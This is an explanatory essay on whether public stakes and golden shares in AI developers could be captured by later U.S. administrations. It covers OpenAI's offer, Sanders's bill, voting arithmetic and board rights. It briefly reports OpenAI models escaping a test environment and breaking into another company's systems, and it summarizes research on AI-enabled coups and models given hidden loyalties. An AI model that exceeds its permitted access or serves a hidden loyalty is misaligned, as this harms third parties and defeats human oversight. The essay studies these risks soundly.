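# Government equity stakes and golden shares in AI companies: can public ownership resist capture by later administrations?

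## What government stakes and golden shares are, and what is proposed for AI companies

A government equity stake is part ownership of a company, which a government holds for the public. A golden share is a special share that gives its holder vetoes or appointment rights out of proportion to the money invested. Governments have used both for decades to rescue banks and carmakers, to keep some control over industries they were selling off, and to collect part of the profit from oil. Until recently, the United States did little of this outside emergencies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Cato Institute estimate that by June 2026 the Trump administration held various kinds of stakes in roughly 20 private companies. That same month, President Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders each argued that the public should own part of the companies that build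 advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

When a president leaves office, the next one inherits the government's shares, along with any votes, board seats or vetoes attached to them. So a plan for public ownership has to work under administrations that its designers would not have chosen. Whether it can depends on who holds the shares, who picks the people who vote them, what those people may decide, and how easy the rules are to change.

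### What a share gives its owner

A company divides its ownership into shares. Each ordinary share carries a claim on the company's profits, but the company pays a dividend only when its directors decide to. A fast-growing company usually reinvests its earnings instead, in which case shareholders gain only if the share price rises.

An ordinary share also carries a vote, which shareholders use to elect directors and to approve or reject a few large decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter (its founding rules). Finally, shareholders have some right to information. Listed companies publish accounts, and in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, a shareholder with a proper reason can inspect certain internal records.

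The board of directors, not the shareholders, runs a company. It hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves major spending and sees confidential plans that ordinary shareholders do not. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders as a whole. Even a director who owes her seat to one large investor may not favor that investor at the company's expense. In a public benefit corporation, a legal form that both OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted, directors must also weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people whom the company affects, but they still answer to the company, and outsiders cannot simply give them orders.

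A shareholder's power rises in jumps as its holding grows. An investor with 5% of the votes can ask questions, make proposals and sell its shares, but the other shareholders can always outvote it. An investor with exactly half can block anything that needs a majority, but it cannot pass a measure if every other shareholder votes against it. With more than half, it can elect the whole board at most companies.

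Companies can also separate the rights that come with an ordinary share. A non-voting share gives its owner a financial stake but no vote. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, so its holder profits if the company does well but has no vote until it buys the shares. A passive stake may consist of ordinary shares, but its owner has agreed not to seek board seats or vote independently on most matters. A golden share may have no economic value, but it lets its holder veto certain decisions, such as a factory closure or a move abroad. The U.S. government took a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's merger with Japan's Nippon Steel.

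The percentage a government owns is therefore a poor guide to the risk of misuse. A government with 10% of a company in non-voting shares has less control than one with a single golden share and no money invested.

### What capture means

Capture here means an administration using public ownership powers for its own political or personal ends, against the purpose for which they were granted. A president would be capturing the stake if he told the public's directors to steer contracts to a donor, or used a veto over a chatbot's release to get more favorable answers about himself. A government that uses its votes for the purpose written into the law is not capturing the stake, even if the company's other owners strongly object to the result.

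People in either party can fear this from the other. A Republican may worry that a Democratic president's appointees would press AI developers to build progressive causes into their models, and a Democrat may worry about Trump's appointees having the same votes. Neither has to oppose public ownership in principle, and part of the difficulty is that each could support it warmly while their own party is in office.

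### The proposed donation from AI companies

The plan for a donated stake came from OpenAI. In April 2026 the company published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of policy proposals that included a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in the growth that AI brings. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching a government stake to administration officials since 2025. According to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*, his original idea was a hybrid of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, and Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children that formally opened in July 2026.

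Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) described a voluntary plan in which AI companies would donate small stakes to seed the fund. It cited industry sources who guessed that the stakes would be between 1% and 5%. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and noted that the government would then have a financial reason to want the company to grow.

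Trump publicly took up the idea on June 5, 2026. He told reporters aboard Air Force One that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public," according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), and that it would make people rich. He later promised to gather about a dozen leading executives to discuss "giving back something to the public," but the meeting had not happened by mid-June, according to Semafor.

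His advisers disagreed about where the shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them to seed Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds shares and other assets for the public. A federally managed fund keeps the shares, and potentially their votes, in one place where an administration has access to them. Putting the shares in millions of children's accounts could spread out the ownership, but someone would still have to decide how to vote them. Semafor reported that officials had not decided.

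Much of the industry was unenthusiastic about the idea. Semafor reported that executives at Microsoft and Meta had been unreceptive, and one AI lobbyist doubted that even the companies that spoke well of it would make a real effort. Republican senators were also wary, including Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, who called it a "head-scratcher."

On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5% stake in the company. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). OpenAI wanted the other leading developers to give similar stakes. Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*.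 A person familiar with the proposal told Axios that the conversations were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had probably not discussed a stake with the administration, but the evidence is thin. Freifeld and Alper, reporting for Reuters that same day, quoted an unnamed source who said the two had not discussed one, and Anthropic declined to comment. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*, attributes the denial to both parties, but the article's text traces it to that one unnamed source. Anthropic had, however, published related ideas, including a sovereign wealth fund and "universal pre-distributive capital accounts," which would give people capital in advance, with priority for workers whose jobs AI threatens.

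It is also unclear how the government would legally accept such a gift. It acquired its Intel stake under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chipmaking, and Axios judged that a deal with the AI developers would likely need an act of Congress. Shortly before Trump Accounts launched in July, the U.S. Department of the Treasury did announce that it would accept large philanthropic gifts of stock for them. But it limited the offer to readily tradable shares of public companies, and OpenAI was still privately held.

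The terms of the donated shares would decide most of what a later president could do with them. If OpenAI issued nonvoting shares, the government could collect any dividends and sell the shares. Ordinary shares would add a modest 5% vote, and a golden share could add a veto. Even a nonvoting stake would create a conflict of interest. In early July the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, and Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a vested interest in that decision. A regulator that owns part of a company gains when it approves the company's products, and it could favor that company over a rival in which it owns nothing. The offer may also give OpenAI influence over the government. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a "political move" to win favor with the administration.

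### Sanders's bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, wants the law to require a far larger stake. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on June 18 as S. 4825, and the Senate sent it to its Finance Committee the same day. BillTrack50's page on the bill lists no later action. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It still merits close reading because it is a complete design that resolves most of the questions left open by the talks between OpenAI and the administration.

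The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* centers on a tax that companies would pay in stock. Under the text on the U.S. Senate's website, the Treasury must hold 50% of a company's shares immediately after the company has paid. The company must create new shares rather than hand over existing ones. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a free-market research group, explains the arithmetic. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more, because issuing 50 would give the Treasury only 50 of 150 shares, or a third. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each holding would be half as large a part of the company. In general, to give a new owner a fraction *f* of a company with *N* shares, the company must issue *fN*/(1 − *f*) new ones. A 5% stake in the same 100-share company would require a little over five new shares.

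Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever a company later issues more shares, including shares for its employees, it must issue an equal number to the fund. This prevents outside investors from diluting the public's half. If a company underpays, the Treasury calculates a penalty using 60% instead of 50%. That could raise the public's holding above half, giving it outright control rather than only the power to block decisions.

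The tax applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI business. AI business covers developing or selling any model trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, along with AI data centers, the chips and other equipment inside them, and advanced robotics. So the bill reaches chipmakers and cloud companies as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Treasury Secretary, in coordination with the Commerce Secretary, would adjust the computing threshold every year, which would give two members of the president's cabinet some say over which developers are taxed.

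The Federal Trade Commission, the federal competition and consumer protection agency, would require companies that also have other businesses to separate their AI business within 90 days, and the public would take half of the AI business only. It is hard to see where to divide a company like Google, which uses AI in nearly everything it sells, let alone how to do it in 90 days.

The shares would go into a trust fund in the Treasury. According to a public summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the fund would likely be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and would pay a 5% annual dividend, which could start at more than $1,000 for everyone in America. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of some 340 million people.

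The bill's text is more tentative than the summary. It authorizes Congress to appropriate up to 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs, for direct payments and for things like health care, education and housing, but Congress would still have to approve the money. The text also provides that no payout shall require the fund to sell its shares. Without sales, the cash has to come from dividends, and since private shareholders would own the other half, the companies would need to pay out about $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, told Semafor that he expected no normal dividends from AI firms "for a very long time." He was talking about government stakes generally, but a lack of dividends would matter most for a plan that relies on them to fund annual checks.

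The Independent Commission for Democratic AI, set up inside the Treasury Department, would manage the fund, cast all of its votes, and choose public representatives to sit on each company's board. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record as *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), Sanders told the Senate on June 1 that the government would have "equal representation" on each board. The bill he introduced 17 days later goes further and would require the commission to place as many representatives on each board as its shares entitle it to elect.

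A fund that owned half of a company's shares could often elect more than half of its board. Under Delaware's default rule, the candidates with the most votes win. At most listed companies some shareholders don't vote, so a fund that voted all its shares would usually cast a majority of the votes and could fill every seat up for election.

Founders could not keep majority control through special shares with extra votes, because the company must give the fund half of every class of shares. A founder who controlled 60% of the votes before the tax would control 30% after it. The same rule would also apply to shares meant to restrain private owners. For example, Anthropic has given a special class of shares, with the power to elect directors, to a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company. Read literally, the bill would give the fund as many of those shares as the trust holds.

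The commission must use its powers to promote five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The public's directors must advance the same goals, and the bill rewrites their fiduciary duty to let them. Pursuing the goals counts as a proper purpose "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company," and no one may sue a representative for advancing them. Sanders's bill needs such a clause because otherwise private shareholders could sue the public's directors for putting safety ahead of profit. But the clause also removes an outside check. Goals as broad as "public safety" could cover many instructions, good and bad, and a shareholder who suspected that a president was using them as a pretext would find it harder to sue.

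The president appoints all seven commissioners, and the Senate confirms them. The president must choose each commissioner from a list submitted by a congressional leader. For five of the seats, that leader must consult the chair and the ranking member (the senior minority-party member) of a committee.

| Seat | Who submits the list | Committee whose leaders must be consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Senate majority leader | None |
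| Vice-chair | Speaker of the House | None |
| Labor interests | Senate majority leader | Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions |
| Experience managing a pension, endowment or sovereign fund | Speaker of the House | House Ways and Means |
| Experience developing or governing AI | Senate majority leader | Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Experience in privacy and data protection | Speaker of the House | House Judiciary |
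| Public safety or national security | Senate majority leader | Senate Armed Services |

Commissioners serve five-year terms, and no more than four may belong to the same party. The president may remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." A legal rule like this, which limits removal to stated reasons, is called for-cause protection. How well it protects commissioners depends on how courts view the president's power to dismiss officials.

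The bill does not quite guarantee the bipartisan list of names described in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The majority leader and the Speaker control every list, both may belong to the president's party, and they only have to consult the minority. The bill sets no minimum length for a list, so a leader could submit a single name. It also does not stagger the terms, so if the first seven commissioners took office together, their terms would end together and one president could replace them all at once. The party cap would still apply, but it allows a majority of four to three, and a president can often find a member of the other party who agrees with him.

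The commission does have safeguards against a different danger, capture by the industry. Commissioners may not own a stake in the companies concerned, have worked for one in the two years before appointment, or take a job with one for five years afterwards. The commission must publish its votes at least quarterly. It may not use the fund's votes to coordinate competing companies, and the fund may not bail out a failing one. Publishing the votes would also help against a meddling president, but only after the fact, and the record would not show an instruction that a White House aide gave by telephone. The bill also requires the commission to manage the fund in consultation with the Secretary of Labor, whom the president can fire at will.

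### The case for public stakes, and the case against

Developers trained their AI models on books, songs, journalism, computer code and social media posts that millions of people wrote, and Sanders says they took this work without permission or payment. "The foundation of AI is our collective human intelligence," he told the Senate. He argues that a public resource that generates wealth should make the public wealthier, as oil has done in Norway and Alaska.

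Sanders also objects that a handful of very rich people are making decisions that will change everyone's life, with no democratic input. He wants the public to have the votes "to block decisions that hurt the public," and he added in his press release that Americans must be able to slow the technology down. This argument is serious because, if advanced AI is as consequential as its developers believe, private control of it is dangerous too. Anyone who fears how a president might use a board seat should also consider what a founder might do if the government has no seat.

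Supporters in the industry and the White House mostly don't address the second argument. Trump talks about partnership and getting rich, and OpenAI presents the stake as a way to share the gains. Anthropic came somewhat closer to Sanders, at least in the phrase his bill quotes, which describes a sovereign wealth fund as a way to "shape the sector's behavior" as well as spread the wealth.

Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies will bear the losses and the federal government will not. The government would lose no money it had invested, because it would have paid nothing for its shares. But the fund would own half of every company, so it would bear half of any fall in value, which would affect families who had come to rely on the yearly payment. Government stakes can also gain value. By early July 2026, Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% since the government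 took its stake, Axios reported, amid a broad rally in chip stocks.

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax," according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. His larger worry, in a passage that Lichtenberg quotes, was that nationalizing AI would speed up "the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward," and that America might beat China but end up with a Chinese-style social credit system. Hours later, Trump spoke in favor of government stakes. Sacks's argument is about capture, and it applies to both the large compulsory stake and the small donated one, though much less strongly if the donated shares carry no votes.

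American Action Forum argues on economic grounds that once the government owns part of some companies, it will tend to pick winners, and companies will compete for its favor instead of for customers. Suppliers might ask "who has the best relationship with the White House?" rather than which product is best. A company with government directors could use them to lobby for rules that keep new rivals out, or to gain an advantage in winning federal contracts. Private directors might also change their votes for fear of government retribution, which would give the public's representatives more influence than their own votes provide. This last effect seems to me the most important, though no one has measured it in AI companies.

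The same critique warns about competition, because under Sanders's bill one shareholder would own half of every large AI company and give all of its directors the same goals. American Action Forum says such common ownership is generally illegal, but that overstates the law. Index funds routinely own parts of competing companies, and the rule the Forum cites, Section 8 of the Clayton Act, forbids one person to serve as a director or officer of two competitors. The practical concern remains, however. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rivals, but it is unclear how anyone would enforce that when every public director has the same goals. Sanders might answer that the public needs some coordination, on safety for example, but his bill does not allow it.

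A donated stake could distort competition by covering too few companies. If only OpenAI gave up 5%, the government would be a part owner of OpenAI but not of its rivals. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud computing network io.net, told Axios that this would amount to "a government stamp of approval" for one company. OpenAI wants the other developers to join, which would ease the problem if they agreed.

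Some critics agree that the public should share in AI companies' gains but say it doesn't need to own stock to do so. "JUST. TAX. THEM.," wrote Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance. Congress could take a percentage of profits, or tax each token, the small unit of text by which AI companies meter their services. A tax would raise money without waiting for dividends, and it wouldn't give any president a vote in a boardroom. I find it hard to see what a voting stake would add as a way to share the money. But a tax would not serve the first purpose Sanders listed in his June speech, which was to give the public a direct role in deciding what the companies do.

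## How an administration could misuse shares and board seats

A president could use the votes that let the public block harmful decisions to help force such decisions through. His power over a company would depend on the rights he inherits. Enough votes would let him replace its leaders, a board seat would let him learn its secrets, and a veto would let him hold up its plans. Even without these rights, he might favor the company over its rivals to raise the value of the government's shares.

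### From votes to a change in the product

A company's chief executive and staff decide how to train a model, who may use it, and for what. Shareholders can influence those decisions only through the directors they elect. If an administration wanted a developer to drop its ban on some kinds of domestic surveillance, it would have to win enough board seats, have the new directors replace the chief executive or frighten her into agreeing, and then rely on her or her successor to rewrite the rules for users.

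At OpenAI, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). It is less clear who would decide at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the company's prospectus that the board make this decision.

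People at each step can refuse. Fiduciary duty obliges directors to vote against a dismissal they believe would harm the company. A chief executive can resign and publicly explain why, and employees can threaten to leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board exercised its legal right to fire Sam Altman. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. A president's directors could meet the same resistance, though investors might hesitate to fight a government that also regulates their other companies.

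An administration may not need to replace a company's executives to influence its decisions. A chief executive who knows that the government, as the largest shareholder, could remove her has a reason to comply before it calls a vote, so the record would show no vote.

### The voting arithmetic

A small stake carries extra weight in a vote because many shareholders don't vote. If the owners of 70% of a company's shares vote, and the government votes all of its own, a 5% stake supplies 7.1% of the votes cast (5/70) and a 10% stake supplies 14.3%. In general, a stake *s* at turnout *t* supplies *s*/*t* of the votes cast.

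Even so, a 5% stake decides only close contests. The other voters hold 65 of the 70 points, so the government can reverse the result only if the side losing among them already has more than 30 of those 65, or about 46%. With a 10% stake, the losing side needs about 42%. Most director elections have no rival candidates and are not nearly that close. A small government holding would therefore matter mainly when another investor had already started a fight for control.

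A government with exactly half of the voting shares can block a motion but can't be sure of passing one. Delaware law requires a majority of all voting shares, including those not voted, for most mergers and charter changes, so the government is one share short at any turnout. In a director election with 70% turnout, though, it casts 71.4% of the votes and can fill the seats.

Founders' extra-vote shares change these results. If founders own 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of their shares has ten votes instead of one, they have 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, while a government with five ordinary shares has 2.6%. Mark Zuckerberg has long controlled Meta with shares of this kind, as have Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Google's parent company, Alphabet.

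Anthropic gave its founders control through a single share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that this Class F share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all shareholder decisions. Holders of the ordinary Class A shares split the other 49.9%, however many shares Anthropic issues. According to the company's filing, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter."

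The table shows how much voting power a government stake would have under each arrangement. The last column assumes that the government owns only ordinary shares and that holders of 70% of ordinary shares vote. A 5% stake then has 2.5 of the 85 points cast, because the founders' 50.1 points always count in full.

| Government's part of the ordinary shares | Part of votes cast if everyone votes | If 70% of shares vote | If 70% vote and founders hold a 50.1% share |
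|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 7.1% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 14.3% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 71.4% | 29.3% |

Founder control can lapse, however. Anthropic's Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders at the company. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. In either case, the government's 5% would again count for 7.1% of the vote. A stake that one administration considered harmless could therefore have more than doubled in voting weight by the time another holds it ten years from now, even if nobody had bought any shares.

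Anthropic has partly prepared for this. After the founders' share disappears, the board will divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. A shareholder who won every seat up for election would then still need two annual elections to replace a majority. That would slow a president down, but two elections fit easily within one four-year term.

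### Who appoints the directors at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's ordinary shareholders do not choose its directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement adopted in October 2025, in which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the business, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation alone has special rights to appoint all of OpenAI Group's directors and replace them at any time. If the government received 5% of the company in ordinary shares, it could not elect any directors.

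A government with a 5% stake could play a small part in removing OpenAI's directors, but the OpenAI Foundation would choose their replacements. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain examined OpenAI's corporate filings, and its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share counts toward the two-thirds and the Foundation objects, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote for dismissal.

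The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Altman that it had formally asked for a delay twice. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If a president's allies pressed for an unsafe release, the committee would be the obvious body to stop them.

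The OpenAI Foundation's oversight of OpenAI's business may be weaker than it looks, because the two boards have nearly the same members. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, those members largely defer to Altman. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone specifically to help with oversight.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware also have some influence over OpenAI. Before agreeing not to oppose its restructuring, they obtained 20 concessions, including 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the Foundation's rights. A deal that gave the federal government its own directors might well narrow them. Neither attorney general works for the president, so they could object when federal officials would not. The Foundation's powers may not all survive a stock-market listing, which OpenAI reportedly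 plans for 2027 or sooner.

Anthropic is already listed. On November 20, it announced that it had closed a public offering of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic 2026). Its board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four directors through a single Class T share, and the other three are elected by the general shareholder vote, where the founders hold 50.1%. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees are meant to be independent enough to weigh the public's interests alongside stockholders'. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors by majority vote (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

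A government that owned Class A shares therefore could not elect anyone while the founders stayed united. It might not receive voting shares at all. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic in Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund also holds 846.8 million nonvoting shares, roughly a twentieth of the company. At the offer price, those shares are worth about $70 billion. A similar gift to the Treasury would be very valuable but would give a president no say in who runs the company.

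It is hard to judge how firmly the trust holds its position. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. A few weeks earlier, in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) had found nothing in the charter then in force that would let other shareholders do so, but presumed that the trust's unpublished agreement contained some such mechanism. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government's shares could ever count toward such a vote. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

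Sanders's bill would override both companies' arrangements by giving the fund half of every class of shares. Anthropic would apparently have to issue the fund a second Class F share and a second Class T share. If the two Class F shares split their 50.1% of the general vote equally, the government would have 25.05% from its Class F share and 24.95% from its half of the Class A shares, for a total of exactly 50%. The trust and the government would each hold one Class T share, so neither could elect the board's majority over the other's objection. The fund would also get half of the special stock through which the OpenAI Foundation appoints directors.

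### What a board seat reveals

A public representative on the board, even one the other directors always outvote, would see a developer's test results for unreleased models, its security weaknesses and its largest contracts. An administration could pass this information to a rival developer it preferred. It could also learn that a political opponent was a customer, or that the company was preparing to sue the government. For example, if a federal agency ordered a developer to withdraw a model, the board would discuss whether to fight the order in court in front of the government's representative.

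An administration could misuse even an observer seat, whose holder attends board meetings without voting. Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, are both observers on OpenAI Group's board. Observers generally owe no fiduciary duty, so the company depends on a confidentiality contract.

The other directors can partly protect the company by asking a colleague with a conflict of interest to leave the room, or by moving a sensitive discussion to a committee she doesn't sit on. A director who passes on secrets breaches her duty of loyalty, and the company can sue her. But if she told a White House aide by phone what she had heard, the company might never be able to prove it.

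Some directors of AI companies already have government backgrounds. Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, sits on Anthropic's safety and risk committee. But the company's trust elected him, and the president can't remove him. A public representative might keep her seat only as long as she pleased the administration.

A board seat also reveals less than people may expect. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were responsible, and that it remains unknown whether the safety committee had heard about earlier failures. A part-time director with no staff mostly sees what management chooses to show her. This would hinder an honest public representative trying to keep the company safe as much as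 a president looking for secrets.

### Trading a veto

The holder of a golden share can veto certain company decisions, and the directors can't override the veto. If a developer needed the government's consent to build a data center abroad, an official could withhold it until the company hired the official's friend or dropped a lawsuit. The chief executive could abandon the project, make the demand public, or go to court and argue that the official was using the veto for something other than its purpose. Each of these takes time, and the company would often lose less by agreeing.

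The case for a golden-share veto is that ordinary shares may be too weak to protect the public. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah argues that the government should hold golden shares in the leading developers to regulate them, much as Britain and other countries have done with privatized utilities. A strong veto is attractive if AI is as dangerous as he believes, but a dangerous official who held the veto would have the same power.

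Governments can make similar trades without owning shares. Nvidia and AMD, which design AI chips, agreed to give the U.S. government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China in exchange for export licenses, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. A golden share would let a government bargain in the same way over company decisions that don't currently require a license.

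### A reason to favor the company

An administration might postpone a safety rule that would delay an AI company's profitable model, or steer a federal contract to the company, to raise the value of the government's shares. It would have this incentive even if the shares carried no votes. Nobody inside the company would have much reason to object, because everyone there would benefit. Resistance would have to come from rivals, Congress or civil servants.

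There is some evidence that this happens at Intel, a chipmaker in which the government holds shares. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast with Patterson, Mallaby described a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they next needed chips. Mallaby suspects that OpenAI hopes for the same treatment, with the government as its "chief salesperson."

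Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, worries that a government with a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a strong incentive to rescue the company if it failed, and to go easy on safety regulation in the meantime, according to Quartz's summary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also heads the council of regulators that watches for threats to the financial system. If the Treasury held the shares, he would be responsible both for their value and for warning the country if AI companies borrowed too much.

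This incentive may be small. The 5% stake that OpenAI proposed was worth less than 1% of what the federal government spends in a year. The government also already has a much larger interest in these companies through the corporate income tax. Avi-Yonah cites the economist Dean Baker, who compares the tax to a partnership in which the government takes 21% of the profits. If that interest doesn't corrupt regulators, another 5% may not either.

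The tax, however, applies to every profitable company at the same rate, while a stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to prefer it to Google. Shares are also more visible than tax receipts. If they were held in millions of children's investment accounts, parents could watch the price fall on the day a regulator blocked a new model. Ownership also creates some pressure to regulate, because, as Avi-Yonah points out, voters might blame the government for any harm it failed to prevent at a company it partly owned.

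### What ownership adds to powers the government already has

The U.S. government can exert considerable power over an AI company without owning any of it, as it did in June 2026. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Tom's Hardware reported that these were the first U.S. export controls on an AI model rather than on hardware. The models stayed offline worldwide until July 1.

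That month, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and limited the initial release at the government's request. Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval. Yet Trump's June executive order had called only for a voluntary system of early government access and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

These events are good evidence that equity would add little to the government's power. No 5% shareholder could have taken Anthropic's best products off the market for nearly three weeks. The government can also award or withhold contracts, investigate companies and change their taxes. Private business partners can have influence without voting shares too. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers hold nonvoting shares, but their contracts give them rights over when the company can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent.

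The opposing view is that influence from inside a company is quieter and harder to challenge in court. An export-control order rests on a statute, and its target can argue that the statute doesn't allow it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court also held that the Constitution bars officials from coercing private companies into suppressing views the government dislikes. But if a board chooses to make the company's chatbot friendlier to the president, courts will usually presume that the directors acted in good faith for the company. Anyone challenging the decision would have to prove that the government had coerced them.

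A user would struggle to sue the company itself. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government for free-speech purposes because Congress had created it to serve public goals and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its board. A private developer with one or two government directors is far from meeting those conditions, so the First Amendment probably wouldn't restrict its chatbot's output.

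Lutnick's reported warning to Altman was also private and required no shares, which weakens the argument about secrecy. Ownership more clearly expands what a government can make a company do. A government can use an export-control order to stop a company from selling a model, but not to choose its chief executive or have its engineers build something new. With enough directors on the board, it could do both. A small nonvoting stake would therefore give the government a financial motive but little new power, while the right to appoint most of the board would give it a kind of control that export law does not.

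### The fear of an AI-enabled coup

Control of a developer could matter far beyond the company. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could help a small group seize power over a country. They reason that anyone who attempts this today needs many soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and that some coups fail because enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do these people's work, a leader would need fewer people's consent.

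The paper describes three ways this could become dangerous. A head of state or company leader could replace human staff with AI systems openly loyal to him. Someone with control over training could give a model a hidden loyalty, which might survive in later models it helped build. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and leave everyone else with weaker ones. In each case, the danger depends on who directs the developer and whether anyone else can see what they are doing and object.

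The argument is a forecast about AI systems more capable and more widely trusted than those in use when it was written. It still affects how much to rely on safeguards inside companies. OpenAI's employees could force Altman's return in 2023 because the company couldn't run without them. If AI did most of their work, threatening to resign would give them less power over directors appointed by a president, or over a founder.

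Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear company leaders as well as heads of state, so their argument doesn't settle whether the government should have a seat. They want several independent groups to be able to inspect the most powerful systems and access their abilities. A public representative could be one of those groups if she could refuse a president's request and keep her job. If he could dismiss her for refusing, her seat would give him access to the developer while he commanded the army and the police.

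## How federal stakes pass from one president to the next

A new president gains control of the government's existing stakes by appointing the heads of the federal departments that hold them. What the president can do with each stake depends on the terms of the deal. At U.S. Steel, the government has sweeping vetoes but no financial interest. At Intel, it owns shares worth tens of billions of dollars but has promised to vote them as the company's directors wish on most matters.

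### What the government holds

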